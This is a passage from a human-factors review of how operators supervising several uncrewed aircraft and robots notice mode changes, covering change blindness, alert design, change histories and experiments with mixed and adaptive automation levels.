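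Teams with mixed modes generally did not take longer than predicted, and in the hardest maze the team with two robots taking intersection commands and one in region-of-interest mode finished well ahead of its prediction. This is evidence against a very long delay when switching between modes, but an extra second or two per switch could go unnoticed in the time it took to collect nine goals. In the hardest maze, operators changed strategy and ignored some robots, which may have saved more time than they lost to any difference between modes. Because the modes were fixed, operators also didn't have to check for mode changes.

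## Why mode changes go unnoticed

If vehicles can change mode by themselves, the operator has to notice each change as it happens or discover it at the next check. People often miss changes on a busy screen, even when they expect them. Alerts help, but they work less well when several vehicles change mode at the same time or when most alerts don't matter. An operator may also see a new mode label without realising what it means for the vehicle.

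### Change blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change that is obvious once pointed out. A change on a screen normally produces a brief flicker or movement that draws the eye. Viewers may miss this signal if they are looking away or something else flashes at the same moment. They can then detect the change only by comparing the screen with their memory of how it looked before. St. John and Smallman (2006) argue in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that such memories are usually too sparse for the comparison, because people take in only the details they need for their current task.

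A change in a mode label is easy to miss. When Aircraft 2 in the flooded valley switches from waypoint mode to self-routing, one word on its status panel replaces another, and a second later the panel shows no sign of the change.

An operator who reads the label after missing a mode change will still learn the correct mode, without having to remember the old one. Change blindness is harmful because an operator who doesn't notice the change isn't prompted to look at the label.

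An interrupted operator misses the flicker altogether, because the changes are over by the time they look back. St. John and Smallman describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated naval airspace on an ordinary map display. They missed 30 per cent of significant changes while watching, and up to 48 per cent of those that happened during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. Aircraft kept moving during the interruptions, so people also had to work out which symbol was which.

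People can miss changes even on an uncrowded display. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) used a naval combat display with only eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of trials, people needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed. On 15 per cent of trials, they made three wrong choices and did no better than guessing after that.

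### Supervising an aircraft and a ground vehicle

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) measured change detection in people who each supervised one simulated aircraft and one simulated ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions.

The participants had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found. The ground vehicle stopped seven times per mission, at a place of interest or an obstacle, and waited for them to choose whether it should continue or take another route. They also answered radio messages. Meanwhile, eight times per mission, the map icon for a target they had already identified jumped two grid squares. They only had to press the space bar when they noticed a jump.

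In the first experiment, 16 people aged 18 to 26 each completed eight missions. Half of the jumps happened when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. The other half happened without a flash, while the person was working on the aircraft's targets.

| When the icon moved | Changes noticed |
|---|---|
| Ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed | 13.3% |
| No flash, all missions | 35.2% |
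| No flash, missions with 10 targets | 42.2% |
| No flash, missions with 20 targets | 28.1% |

The number of targets made no difference to the changes that coincided with a flash, perhaps because people noticed so few of them anyway.

The flashing bar was an alert, so an alert about one vehicle may hide a change elsewhere. The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the flash, because people also had to open the ground vehicle's window and decide what it should do. But Parasuraman and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Durlach with a simpler distraction. A window closing on a military map display cut detection of moved icons from 79 to 37 per cent.

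The second experiment tested whether automation could help. Another 16 people each completed 12 missions, all with 20 targets. In the manual condition, they identified every target themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes.

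| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant except the one between static and adaptive automation on the situation awareness questions. These were yes-or-no questions, such as whether enemy troops were in a particular sector. Guessing would have given a score of about 50 per cent, so people in the manual condition probably left many unanswered.

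When the software took over another task, people noticed nearly twice as many changes or more, even though it did nothing to make the icons more noticeable. This suggests that much of the blindness came from competition for attention, and that reducing an operator's other work could also improve their mode awareness. Even in the best condition, people missed about four changes in ten.

The advantage of adaptive over static automation is harder to explain. The software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so nearly everyone received the same help at the same time as in the static condition. Tailoring the help to each person can hardly explain a difference of 15 percentage points. With only 16 participants, some of that difference may be due to chance.

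No vehicle changed mode in either experiment, and participants were not asked which mode a vehicle was in. They could spot a moved icon only by noticing the jump or remembering the old position, whereas an operator can read a mode label at any time. The detection rates therefore show how easily people miss a change on a busy display, but they aren't estimates of how many mode changes an operator would miss.

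### When little seems to be happening

Operators can also be slow to notice a problem because a vehicle has needed little from them. In the earlier experiment with a robot that sometimes got stuck, people without an alarm were slower to notice if it had been following waypoints. Goodrich and colleagues concluded that more autonomy lets people become engaged in another task, here arithmetic. People who have set waypoints also lack the feedback that steering gives, which quickly reveals when the robot stops responding.

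The average delays were at most about three seconds. However, there was only one robot, and its map stayed in view beside the arithmetic problems. An operator with six vehicles on separate panels would probably take longer. A mode change can also be less visible than a stop, because the vehicle may keep moving as before.

Attention can also fade over a long watch. In an experiment published in 2019, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. The aircraft followed their routes automatically, and about two small jobs came up each minute. One kind of job was to count green diamonds on an image. The other was to check whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. The software suggested an answer for each job, and the student had to confirm or change it. Its suggestions were right 87 per cent of the time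 for about half the students and 60 per cent for the rest.

With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank job held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see the aircraft nearing the end of their routes. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software. Accuracy at counting diamonds was erratic in the first hour but mostly held up in the second. For both jobs, students left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

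In standard laboratory tests of sustained attention, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. The variety of jobs may have delayed the decline here. The students did not find the work hard (their average workload ratings were 32 to 40 out of 100), but their sense of engagement dropped sharply.

On the tank job, students accepted fewer of the software's suggestions as time went on, even when the software was reliable. The researchers had expected tired students to accept more. Judging suggestions may have become an extra task, which the students avoided by ignoring them. Operators might also ignore mode alerts late in a quiet shift.

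The experiment did not test mode awareness, but an operator who similarly left a vehicle's proposals unopened would face more risk under management by exception than under management by consent. Fading attention may also add to the waits caused by lost awareness that Cummings and Mitchell measured, although their sessions lasted only 30 minutes.

### Alerts and change histories

The alarm worked well for one stuck robot. For larger displays, researchers have also tried a written list of changes, called a change history. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John review two experiments, first reported in 2003 and 2005, that compared such lists with other aids.

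In the 2003 experiment, students watched a simulated naval airspace containing 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, such as a new course or speed. They did this both while monitoring the display and after a minute of mental arithmetic. The students who had only the map correctly identified 34 per cent of critical changes. Their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 26 per cent once they had tried it. An operator who overestimates their ability in this way may see little need for an aid.

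A list of changes beside the map improved performance. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not improve it further. The most effective aid was a sortable list that highlighted an aircraft on the map when people selected its entry. On the crowded map, people identified changes 80 per cent faster with this list than with the map alone, and 40 per cent faster than with the circles.

The 2005 experiment added an instant replay, which showed the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed.

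| Display | Significant changes detected |
|---|---|
| Map alone | 60% |
| Replay | 60% |
| Replay with changes marked | Nearly 80% |
| Linked list of changes | 100% |

People still had to spot the changes themselves in the unmarked replay, and they lost sight of the live map while watching the replay.

St. John and Smallman describe the drawbacks of simpler alerts. A pop-up message covers part of the map, gives little information until the operator opens it, and takes the operator's attention even when the change is unimportant. Circles all look alike, so the operator can't tell which change is most urgent or which came first. They recommend that software detect the changes, announce them unobtrusively at the edge of the screen, and list them in a summary the operator can sort. They would show details on the map only when the operator asks for them. In a different task, however, people did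 better when new messages appeared on the map immediately. St. John and Smallman suggest that extra clutter may be worth accepting just after an interruption, when the operator's main job is to catch up.

For a team of vehicles, a log entry might read "14:32, Aircraft 2, waypoint to self-routing, low battery". The log would show the order of events as well as the current mode. This could help operators avoid a common mistake seen in keeping-track experiments, where people recall the previous value instead of the current one.

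In the tests that favoured the linked list, people had few other demands while looking for changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar list under a heavier workload. In the experiment, 51 students defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, judging how soon each hostile one would arrive and firing missiles. An aircraft could turn hostile at any time. About half the students had the list.

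| Result | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Mental load, out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The difference in missed changes was not significant, but the difference in mental load was. Hostile aircraft also hit the ship significantly more often when students had the list, which they looked at only 2.4 per cent of the time.

Vallières and colleagues then gave 39 other students the same display but only one task, which was to report critical changes. This time the students missed far fewer changes with the list, and their mental load was lower. They looked at it for 11.5 per cent of the time. A change history therefore seems to help people who have time to read it. An operator of several vehicles often won't have time, so the busier experiment is probably the better guide.

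The list was also long, because it included all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, only eight of which were critical. A list of only mode changes could be much shorter. If twelve vehicles each changed mode once every ten minutes, the list would gain about five entries in four minutes. A busy operator might be able to follow that many, but none of these experiments tested this.

### When vehicles change together

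A single cause such as jamming can set off an alert for every vehicle at once, and the alerts then compete for the operator's attention, much as the flashing status bar competed with the moving icon. If every vehicle has the same beep, the operator can hear that something has changed but not how many vehicles it affects, and red circles around all of them are hardly more useful.

Suppose jamming triggers alerts for six vehicles and the operator needs eight seconds to deal with each alert. One of the vehicles is about to take a dangerous new route, and the operator has 20 seconds to veto it. They can deal with only two alerts in that time. If they choose the order at random, they have a one in three chance of vetoing the route. If the display puts the alert with the nearest deadline at the top, they can deal with it in the first eight seconds.

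Software could also combine the alerts into one message, such as "Link lost: five aircraft returning to base, ground vehicle in manual". The operator would learn the cause and all six modes at once. Simply hiding most of the alerts is less promising. When Lewis and colleagues showed people one failed robot at a time, in order of failure, they did not reach the robots significantly sooner than with no alarms.

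### When most alerts don't matter

Goodrich and colleagues note that false alarms can make warnings much less effective. Even an accurate alert about a mode change can waste the operator's time. The control station can usually detect a mode change if the radio link is working, but it may not be able to determine whether the operator needs to respond.

Suppose twelve vehicles each change mode once every ten minutes, making 72 changes an hour, and only six of these need a response. If the software alerts the operator to all six and to a third of the other 66, the operator gets 28 alerts an hour, and only about one in five needs a response. An operator who has just dismissed several unimportant alerts may well dismiss the next one too.

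Missed alerts could greatly reduce mode awareness. In the earlier calculation of unseen mode changes, an operator of twelve vehicles who received reliable alerts for nine changes in ten had a 72 per cent chance of knowing every vehicle's current mode. If the operator takes in only half of those alerts, the chance drops to 16 per cent. Suppressing every alert that needs no action would also reduce awareness, because such alerts can still keep the operator's knowledge current. A quiet entry in a list may suit them better than a sound or a flash.

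People also ignore such information for reasons other than distrust. Vallières and colleagues concluded that the students were probably too busy to make sense of the list. They also considered whether unimportant entries had discouraged the students from using it, but thought this unlikely because use would then have declined during the session, and it didn't.

### Seeing a mode without understanding it

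An operator may look straight at a changed label and not take it in. Vallières and colleagues tracked the eyes of the students defending the ship and found that the students looked at nearly 90 per cent of critical changes within 15 seconds. Those with the list were more likely than the others to look at a critical change and still miss it. Vallières and colleagues attribute this to overloaded attention, which left people unable to compare what they saw with what they remembered or to work out what it meant.

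Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* gives an example that did involve modes, from an experiment that Mumaw and other researchers published in 2007. Twenty airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. During cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it would not start its planned descent. The pilots needed to change the mode to VNAV PTH.

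| What the pilots did before the descent point | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Made sure the aircraft was in the correct mode | 4 |
| Looked at the wrong mode's label but did nothing | 9 |
| Did not look at the label or correct the mode | 7 |

Many of the pilots who missed the descent were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level. The nine who looked at the label may not have registered which version of VNAV it showed, or may not have known how that version behaves. A flashing label might have helped the seven who never looked, but it would have been little help to a pilot who read "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expected the aircraft to descend.

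This is direct evidence that people can look at a mode label and fail to act on it, although it comes from one situation in a single aircraft. An operator of several vehicles may have the same difficulty, with more sets of modes to remember and less time for each.

St. John and Smallman treat detecting a change and working out its implications as separate stages, and a display can help with both. If Aircraft 2's alert reads only "self-routing", the operator must remember that its new route will take effect unless they veto it in time. They don't have to remember this rule if the alert reads "new route starts in 20 seconds unless vetoed". The longer message takes more time to read, so it would be best kept for changes with a deadline.

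Researchers also need several measures to tell the two failures apart. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other methods, such as briefly hiding the display and asking for a current value, testing what people know about each mode, and recording what they do. For Aircraft 2, a researcher could check whether the operator looked at the label, could name the mode with the display hidden, knew what would happen to the route, and vetoed it in time.

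## What happens when automation levels are mixed within one mission

Automation levels can differ between tasks, as when software plans every aircraft's route but a person assigns the targets. They can also differ between vehicles, as when one aircraft changes its route without approval and another waits for approval. Between 2009 and 2011, Calhoun, Ruff, Draper and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested mixed levels across two linked tasks. People worked faster when the two tasks had similar levels. The researchers thought similar levels improved mode awareness, but other explanations also fit the results. No experiment in the series gave different aircraft different levels.

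### The ALOA simulation

The experiments used Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA), a simulation in which one person supervises several uncrewed aircraft. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005), by Johnson, Leen and colleagues, describes an early version with separate levels of automation for allocating tasks to aircraft, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. A researcher could therefore automate one task heavily and leave another largely to the operator.

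The linked tasks were allocation and rerouting. When new targets needed photographing, the operator assigned them to aircraft and then changed the aircraft's routes to reach them. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013) describes the steps in a later version with three aircraft.

1. A sound and a chat message announced the new targets. The operator told the software to allocate them, checked that it had allocated 100 per cent, and repeated the step if it had not.
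2. The operator pressed one button to replan all the routes. For each aircraft, the software showed the old route, a new one that fitted the current rules of engagement, and another that fitted different rules.
3. The operator approved a route for each aircraft, looked for errors on the map, such as a path through a high-threat area, and replanned if necessary.

This happened at least five times in a 15-minute trial. In pilot studies, allocation took about 7.5 seconds on average and rerouting about 34.5 seconds, so the two tasks would take about three and a half minutes of each trial. The operator also had 30 images to analyse, unidentified aircraft and warning lights to watch for, and chat messages to answer.

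### Experiments with similar and mixed levels

Ruff and Calhoun summarise the whole series. The first experiment, published in 2009, mainly tested whether the simulation worked. It compared three levels of automation for rerouting, with one aircraft or three. People took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking the software's work, which sometimes contained mistakes.

The second experiment, also from 2009, set the automation level for allocation and rerouting separately to low or high. People made more of the selections by hand at the low level, while the software carried out many of the steps at the high level. The levels were similar when both tasks had the same level and mixed when one was low and the other high. The researchers also varied how reliable the routing software was.

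On average, people completed both allocation and rerouting faster when the two tasks had similar levels of automation. The researchers use the term "automation transference" for cases where the automation level of one task affects performance on another. The levels also affected image analysis, the most frequent task. Ruff and Calhoun thought this was most likely because high automation left people more time for the images, an explanation that doesn't depend on the levels matching. Participants reported fairly low workloads, so the results may not apply to a busy operator.

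The team therefore repeated the experiment with more frequent and harder tasks, and published the results in 2011. Performance was again better with similar levels of automation, this time on several tasks. The researchers took this as further evidence of mode errors. They warned that adjusting each task's level separately could reduce mode awareness enough to cancel the benefits of automation.

Setting both tasks to a high level was risky because people seemed to become complacent when rerouting was highly automated, and might miss a routing error that followed a series of correct routes. When the routing software was less reliable, they did better at the low level, where they were more involved in the work.

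Another experiment, published in 2011, varied the reliability of the automation on both tasks and made rerouting harder by requiring people to inspect each route on the map instead of just confirming its settings. The automation level of one task again influenced performance on others, but Ruff and Calhoun do not report whether similar levels were better than mixed ones in this experiment.

In 2012 the team ran a similar experiment with 12 people who had also completed personality questionnaires. The performance results resembled the earlier ones. People who scored high on a trait labelled "emotion" were more accurate at rerouting at either automation level, but more accurate at allocation only when it was highly automated. This might mean the best combination of levels differs from person to person. However, the team compared many measures in a small group, so some of these relationships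 could be due to chance.

Ruff and Calhoun report that similar automation levels have an advantage over mixed ones, but not how large it is, which matters for design. If mixed levels slowed both tasks by 10 per cent in the version Miller describes, the operator would lose about 4 seconds per round, or 21 seconds in a 15-minute trial. That loss might be acceptable, unless it came from occasional serious errors rather than a slight delay every time.

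### Was mode awareness the reason?

One strength of comparing similar and mixed levels is that any general advantage of high or low automation cancels out, because each task is at the low level in half of the similar combinations and half of the mixed ones. Any remaining difference depends on how the two levels combine.

Even so, the averages for similar and mixed levels can hide very different patterns. The rerouting times below are invented to show this.

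| Allocation level | Rerouting level | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 50 s | 50 s |
| High | High | 30 s | 30 s |
| Low | High | 34 s | 38 s |
| High | Low | 54 s | 50 s |
| **Average, similar levels** | | **40 s** | **40 s** |
| **Average, mixed levels** | | **44 s** | **44 s** |

In pattern A, a mismatch adds 4 seconds whichever task has the higher level, as one would expect if mixed levels confused people. In pattern B, automating allocation makes no difference when people reroute by hand, but saves 8 seconds when rerouting is automated too, possibly because people who have barely worked on the allocation are ready to approve the routes sooner. The two patterns have the same averages, even though pattern B can occur without anyone being wrong about a level.

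Pattern A could also come from switching between tasks. An operator who has just allocated targets by hand and turns to automated rerouting must go from building a plan to checking one, which could slow them even if they know both automation levels perfectly. This explanation is at least as plausible as poor mode awareness.

This explanation does not easily account for why similar levels also sped up allocation, which came before rerouting in each round. If the delay came only from changing procedures between the two tasks, it should have affected rerouting alone. The previous round's rerouting could have slowed the next allocation, but people usually handled images and other tasks in between. Perhaps they found it harder throughout the trial to work with two procedures than with one.

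Mixed levels may also slow people because the tasks are linked. A person who assigns the targets by hand learns which aircraft has which target and can use this when planning routes. If the software assigns them, the person may have to work out the assignments before rerouting by hand, even if they know the automation level of both tasks. This delay would occur mainly when automation was high for allocation and low for rerouting.

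The researchers seem to have inferred mode awareness from performance, since Ruff and Calhoun mention no test of what people thought the levels were. A direct test would be simple in the version Miller describes, where a panel beside the map shows the current levels. A researcher could hide the panel, ask people for the level of each task, and compare their speed with and without mixed levels when they answered correctly. If mixed levels still slowed people who knew them, mode awareness could not be the whole explanation.

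The kind of mistake would also help show whether an operator is wrong about the automation level or just adjusting to a new procedure. Someone who wrongly believes allocation is at the high level may wait for the software to do a step they have to do themselves. Someone who knows the level but is still adjusting should do the right thing a little late. Average completion time doesn't distinguish between the two.

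Mode awareness therefore remains a reasonable explanation, but the experimental evidence that combinations of levels matter is stronger than the evidence for why they matter. A designer can't predict the effect of a new combination by measuring the effect of each task's level separately and adding the results.

### When are two levels equal?

Ruff and Calhoun leave open whether mode awareness would suffer if the levels differed only slightly, for example if every task used an intermediate level, and whether performance improves when levels are consistent across the mission. They also ask what makes levels on different tasks equal. If software offers several allocations and several routes, it isn't obvious that the allocation and routing tasks are at the same level.

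The ten-level scale would put choosing a route and choosing an allocation at the same level, because the software offers a set of options for both. But choosing a route may require much more thought. A designer could instead match the tasks by the number of steps left to the operator or by the time those steps take, and each method might pair the levels differently.

Keeping what happens when the operator does nothing consistent may be the most useful way to avoid mode errors. Miller's experiment shows why with an image task in which people had 20 seconds to count the green diamonds in each image.

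| Level | What the software offered | If the person did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Eight possible answers | The image disappeared and counted as a miss |
| Medium | The same eight, with one recommended | The image disappeared and counted as a miss |
| High | One answer to accept or reject | The software accepted its own answer |

The low and medium levels give different amounts of help, but at both, an image gets no answer if the operator doesn't respond. At the high level, the recommended answer goes through instead. The recommendation was wrong for six of the 30 images, so an operator who ignored every image at the high level would let six wrong answers through.

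In the same simulation, the operator had to approve each aircraft's route during rerouting. A designer might call both rerouting and image analysis "highly automated", but if the operator did nothing, the routes would be held up while the image answers went through. Labelling both tasks "high" could encourage the mode errors that similar levels are supposed to prevent.

Some systems raise the automation level to help an overloaded operator or lower it to keep them alert. Ruff and Calhoun point out that these changes could do more harm than good if they increase mode confusion. They also want researchers to measure operators' trust and alertness, because the automation level might affect performance through these rather than through mode awareness.

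### Which level should the tasks share?

Even if similar levels are better, a designer still has to pick one. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a 2002 experiment. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft that attacked targets. Each condition used only one level, so the experiment shows how each level performed by itself, not what happens when people work with several at once.

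According to Chen and colleagues, mission efficiency (targets destroyed per missile fired) and aircraft survival were both best under management by consent. Situation awareness was also highest under consent, followed by manual control and then management by exception. It fell at every automation level as people took on more aircraft, most sharply under manual control.

Management by consent probably helped because people had to look at each proposal before anything happened, but didn't have to do all the work themselves. But when the software was right only 95 per cent of the time, people reported a higher workload under consent than under exception, because they double-checked its proposals. Their trust in this less reliable software also fell as the number of aircraft grew, under both approaches.

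Later work did not clearly confirm the advantage of consent. In 2004, Ruff and colleagues tested consent and exception with two or four aircraft, using software that proposed new routes and identified targets. Performance under consent was not significantly better. Under exception, workload rose with time pressure, although the researchers had expected exception to relieve participants. But participants hardly used the automated help at any level, so the experiment is a poor test of either consent or exception.

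In 2006, Cummings and Mitchell reported a different result for a simulation with four aircraft. According to Chen and colleagues, people using management by exception were best at perceiving and understanding the situation, but not at predicting what would happen next. They also destroyed more targets by mistake than people with less automation. None of these results measures mode awareness.

Approval is not a reliable sign of awareness, because operators may not understand what they are approving even when they know that the automation needs their consent. In a 2001 simulation by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots using consent-based automation under time pressure often failed to notice conflicts before they gave consent, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

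The best level may also depend on the task. In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, most airline pilots preferred management by consent under normal circumstances. They preferred management by exception when time was short, their workload was high, or the task was very complex or less critical. A designer who followed these preferences would mix levels, perhaps using consent for releasing a weapon and exception for pointing a camera.

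Team size is another reason to mix automation levels. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a 2016 study with experienced operators, notes that in earlier work one person could control much larger teams only with management by exception. A designer who wants both a large team and human approval of important actions will therefore find it hard to use one level for everything.

Mixing levels can be worthwhile even if it slows people slightly. If both tasks start at the low level in pattern A and the designer raises only rerouting to high, rerouting time falls from 50 to 34 seconds. Even if the mismatch makes allocation 4 seconds slower, the operator saves 12 seconds per round, or a minute over five rounds. Raising both levels would save more time, but the designer may have good reasons to leave allocation to a person. A serious mode error could easily outweigh these savings, so the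 average delay alone is not enough to decide whether to mix levels.

### Mixing levels between vehicles

In the ALOA experiments, each task had one automation level that applied to all the aircraft. An operator with three aircraft had to know two levels, one for allocation and one for rerouting, and would have had the same two with twelve aircraft. If each aircraft can have its own level, the number of levels to track grows with the number of aircraft.

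| How the levels vary | Levels to know with 3 aircraft | Levels to know with 12 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Between two tasks | 2 | 2 |
| Between aircraft | 3 | 12 |
| Between both | 6 | 24 |

When levels differ only between tasks, the operator can also tell the level from the task. For example, the rerouting procedure is the same for every aircraft. If levels differ between aircraft, the operator may have to approve a new route for one aircraft but veto it in time for the next. The operator must then remember the level for each aircraft. In the keeping-track experiments, remembering the value of one attribute for several objects caused the most interference. Mixing levels between vehicles could therefore cause more difficulty than the ALOA results suggest.

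There is also an argument from air traffic control that mixing automation levels between vehicles should be easier than mixing them within each one. Researchers have compared giving software certain functions for every flight with giving it certain flights entirely. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, points out that assigning whole flights avoids mixed authority over any one of them. The control centre at Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a system in which software would handle the simple, routine flights and controllers would keep the complex ones.

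Vehicles often affect one another, so an operator cannot always hand one over completely and stop thinking about its automation level. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* describes "mixed conflicts", in which a person controls one of two conflicting flights and software controls the other. To resolve the conflict, the controller needs to know which flight the software controls and what the software is likely to do. Two uncrewed aircraft that share a search area could present the same problem.

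In two experiments, air traffic controllers tended not to keep the division of flights they were given. In the first, *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2021), six professional controllers could assign each flight to themselves or to the software. They mostly ignored the software's suggested allocations and delegated most flights to it. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024), de Rooij, Tisza and Borst likewise found that almost all controllers departed from the initial allocation. The researchers suggested that the software's limited abilities and feedback had contributed to this, and that allocation should stay flexible or account for how flights interact.

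The six controllers' choices made the traffic less mixed, as one would expect if managing mixed traffic were hard work. However, they also trusted the software highly, and may have delegated flights because they thought it would do the job well. Assigning the flights themselves may also have helped them remember which flights they had and which the software had, an advantage that an operator loses when vehicles change automation level by themselves. Unlike uncrewed vehicles, airliners also carry pilots, who can question an instruction or act on their own.

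In a 2006 experiment by Riley and Strater, summarised by Chen and colleagues, people guided two ground robots through a maze. In some conditions, they controlled one robot by hand while supervising the other, whose level of automation varied. People who controlled the robots one after the other had slightly higher situation awareness than those who controlled both at once, but controlling both at once gave the best navigation and the lowest workload.

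These general scores do not show whether people knew the second robot's level. Two robots would also make an easy test, because a person steering one by hand can hardly forget which one it is and has only one other level to remember. The three-robot maze experiment by Crandall and colleagues also had teams with mixed modes, but it measured only how quickly people collected the goals.

It is hard to find an experiment that gives several vehicles different automation levels and then asks the operator to name each vehicle's level. The evidence that mixing levels between vehicles harms mode awareness is therefore indirect. It comes from the ALOA results, which concern tasks rather than vehicles and probably reflect more than mode awareness, and from memory experiments that did not involve vehicles.

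## Whether the operator or the system changes the mode

How much an operator knows about a mode change depends partly on who or what started it. When the Air Force researchers tested mixed automation levels, they set each task's level in advance, so operators had no changes to track during a trial. In other experiments, they let the level change partway through, either when the operator commanded it or when a software rule triggered it. A vehicle can also change its own mode in response to something that happens to it.

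| What starts the change | What the operator knows beforehand | What the operator must notice afterwards | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's command | The vehicle, the new mode and the timing | Whether the vehicle obeyed | Deciding on the change and giving the command |
| A rule based on the operator's performance | That the rule exists, but rarely when it will act | That the level has changed, and in which direction | Checking the level and adjusting to a new procedure |
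| The vehicle's response to an event | The trigger, if they have learned it and can see it coming | Which vehicle changed, and to what | Checking every vehicle and helping any that have stopped |

A performance rule usually adds automation when the operator is struggling, which is also when they are least likely to notice a change. A mode change that a vehicle makes on its own is easier to foresee in principle. In the flooded valley, an operator who knows the rule and watches the battery gauge can tell that Aircraft 2 will soon switch to self-routing. But the gauge is on that aircraft's panel, and the operator may be busy with the ground vehicle.

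Some mode changes also require the operator to act. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a mixed team of robots that normally work autonomously. At certain points of interest, a robot suspends its mission and waits for the operator to tell it where to take a measurement. If the operator doesn't notice, the robot stays idle.

### How the Air Force rule worked

In the first Air Force experiment on adaptive automation, published in 2011, software tracked how well people did five types of task in the ALOA simulation and used the results to set the automation level of one task, image analysis. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants did better on image analysis and on other tasks when the level adapted than when it stayed fixed. The participants also preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload.

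However, the rule raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. Ruff and Calhoun's explanation is that performance tends to be better at a high level, which made the threshold for lowering the level harder to meet. This seems odd at first, because good performance was supposed to lower the level.

One possible reason is that automation improved accuracy more than speed. In the version of the simulation that Miller used, people got about 62 per cent of images right at the lowest level of automation and 86 per cent at the highest, but took about 12 seconds at every level. The rule in that version counted only times under 10 seconds as fast. If the first rule had a similar threshold, people would seldom have met it, and a few slow responses could have left them at a high level for a long time.

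In the next experiment, published in 2012, the researchers made the rule asymmetric, so that the level was easier to lower than to raise. People then spent more time at lower levels and still did the image task faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

In the rule Miller describes, the software compared the time someone took to finish each task with an expected range, such as 10 to 13 seconds for an image or 33 to 36 seconds for rerouting. It kept a tally that started at 2. A slow time added 1, a fast time subtracted 1, and a time within the range left the tally unchanged. The image task moved up a level when the tally reached 5 and down a level when it reached 0. After either change, the tally returned to 2.

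From the starting value, it therefore took three slow times to raise the level but only two fast ones to lower it. Suppose someone at the middle level is equally likely to be slow or fast, ignoring times within the range. The chance that the tally reaches 5 before 0, so that the next change is upwards, is 40 per cent. It would be 50 per cent under a symmetric rule that needs three times in either direction. If 60 per cent of the times are slow, the chance of an upward change is 64 per cent under the asymmetric rule and 77 per cent under the symmetric one.

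The tally could not fall below 0 at the lowest level, so an operator who had been working quickly could need five slow task times before the software gave any help. To predict a change, operators would have had to time themselves to within a second or two on several kinds of task and keep the tally in their heads. During the trials, Miller did not tell them how they were doing.

### What people noticed about the changes

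Miller compared this rule with one that gave more weight to important tasks. Half of the 32 participants worked under each rule for three 15-minute trials. Under the weighted rule, a single slow or fast time on allocation or rerouting was enough to change the level.

| Measure | Equal weights | Weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Level changes per trial | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Time at the lowest level | 64% | 76% |
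| How often the automation surprised people, out of 5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The differences in the number of changes and in surprise were statistically significant, but the difference in time at the lowest level was not. The two groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy on the image task.

People under the weighted rule had nearly twice as many mode changes but felt less surprised. They may have expected the software to react to a slow response on an important task. The difference in surprise was the only significant one among the many things the questionnaire measured, so it could also be due to chance.

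When the level changed, a line of text below the map announced an update but didn't name the new level, which appeared in a separate panel. People in both groups rated how well they noticed changes at about 4 out of 5, but how much attention they paid to them at only about 2.2. These ratings don't measure how many changes people missed, because people can't report changes they didn't notice.

The rule could also be a poor measure of how well someone was coping. In the 2012 experiment, one participant rushed through the health task, which only required clicking on warning lights, because it was easier than the image task. These quick times kept the image task at a low level of automation while other work suffered. Miller reports that many participants in the ALOA studies admitted ignoring images in favour of simpler tasks.

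Many of Miller's participants wanted the software to act before their performance fell, for example when several images were about to arrive. Miller suggests that the number of images waiting might work as a trigger. Operators could see that queue on the screen, so the changes would probably be easier to predict. But Miller warns that a rule based only on workload might keep the level high and make mode awareness worse.

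### Does the timing of the changes matter?

People might have done better with adaptive automation only because any change in automation level kept them alert. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 24 people. The automation level of the image task followed the asymmetric performance rule for one group and changed over time for the other, at a rate taken from an earlier adaptive experiment.

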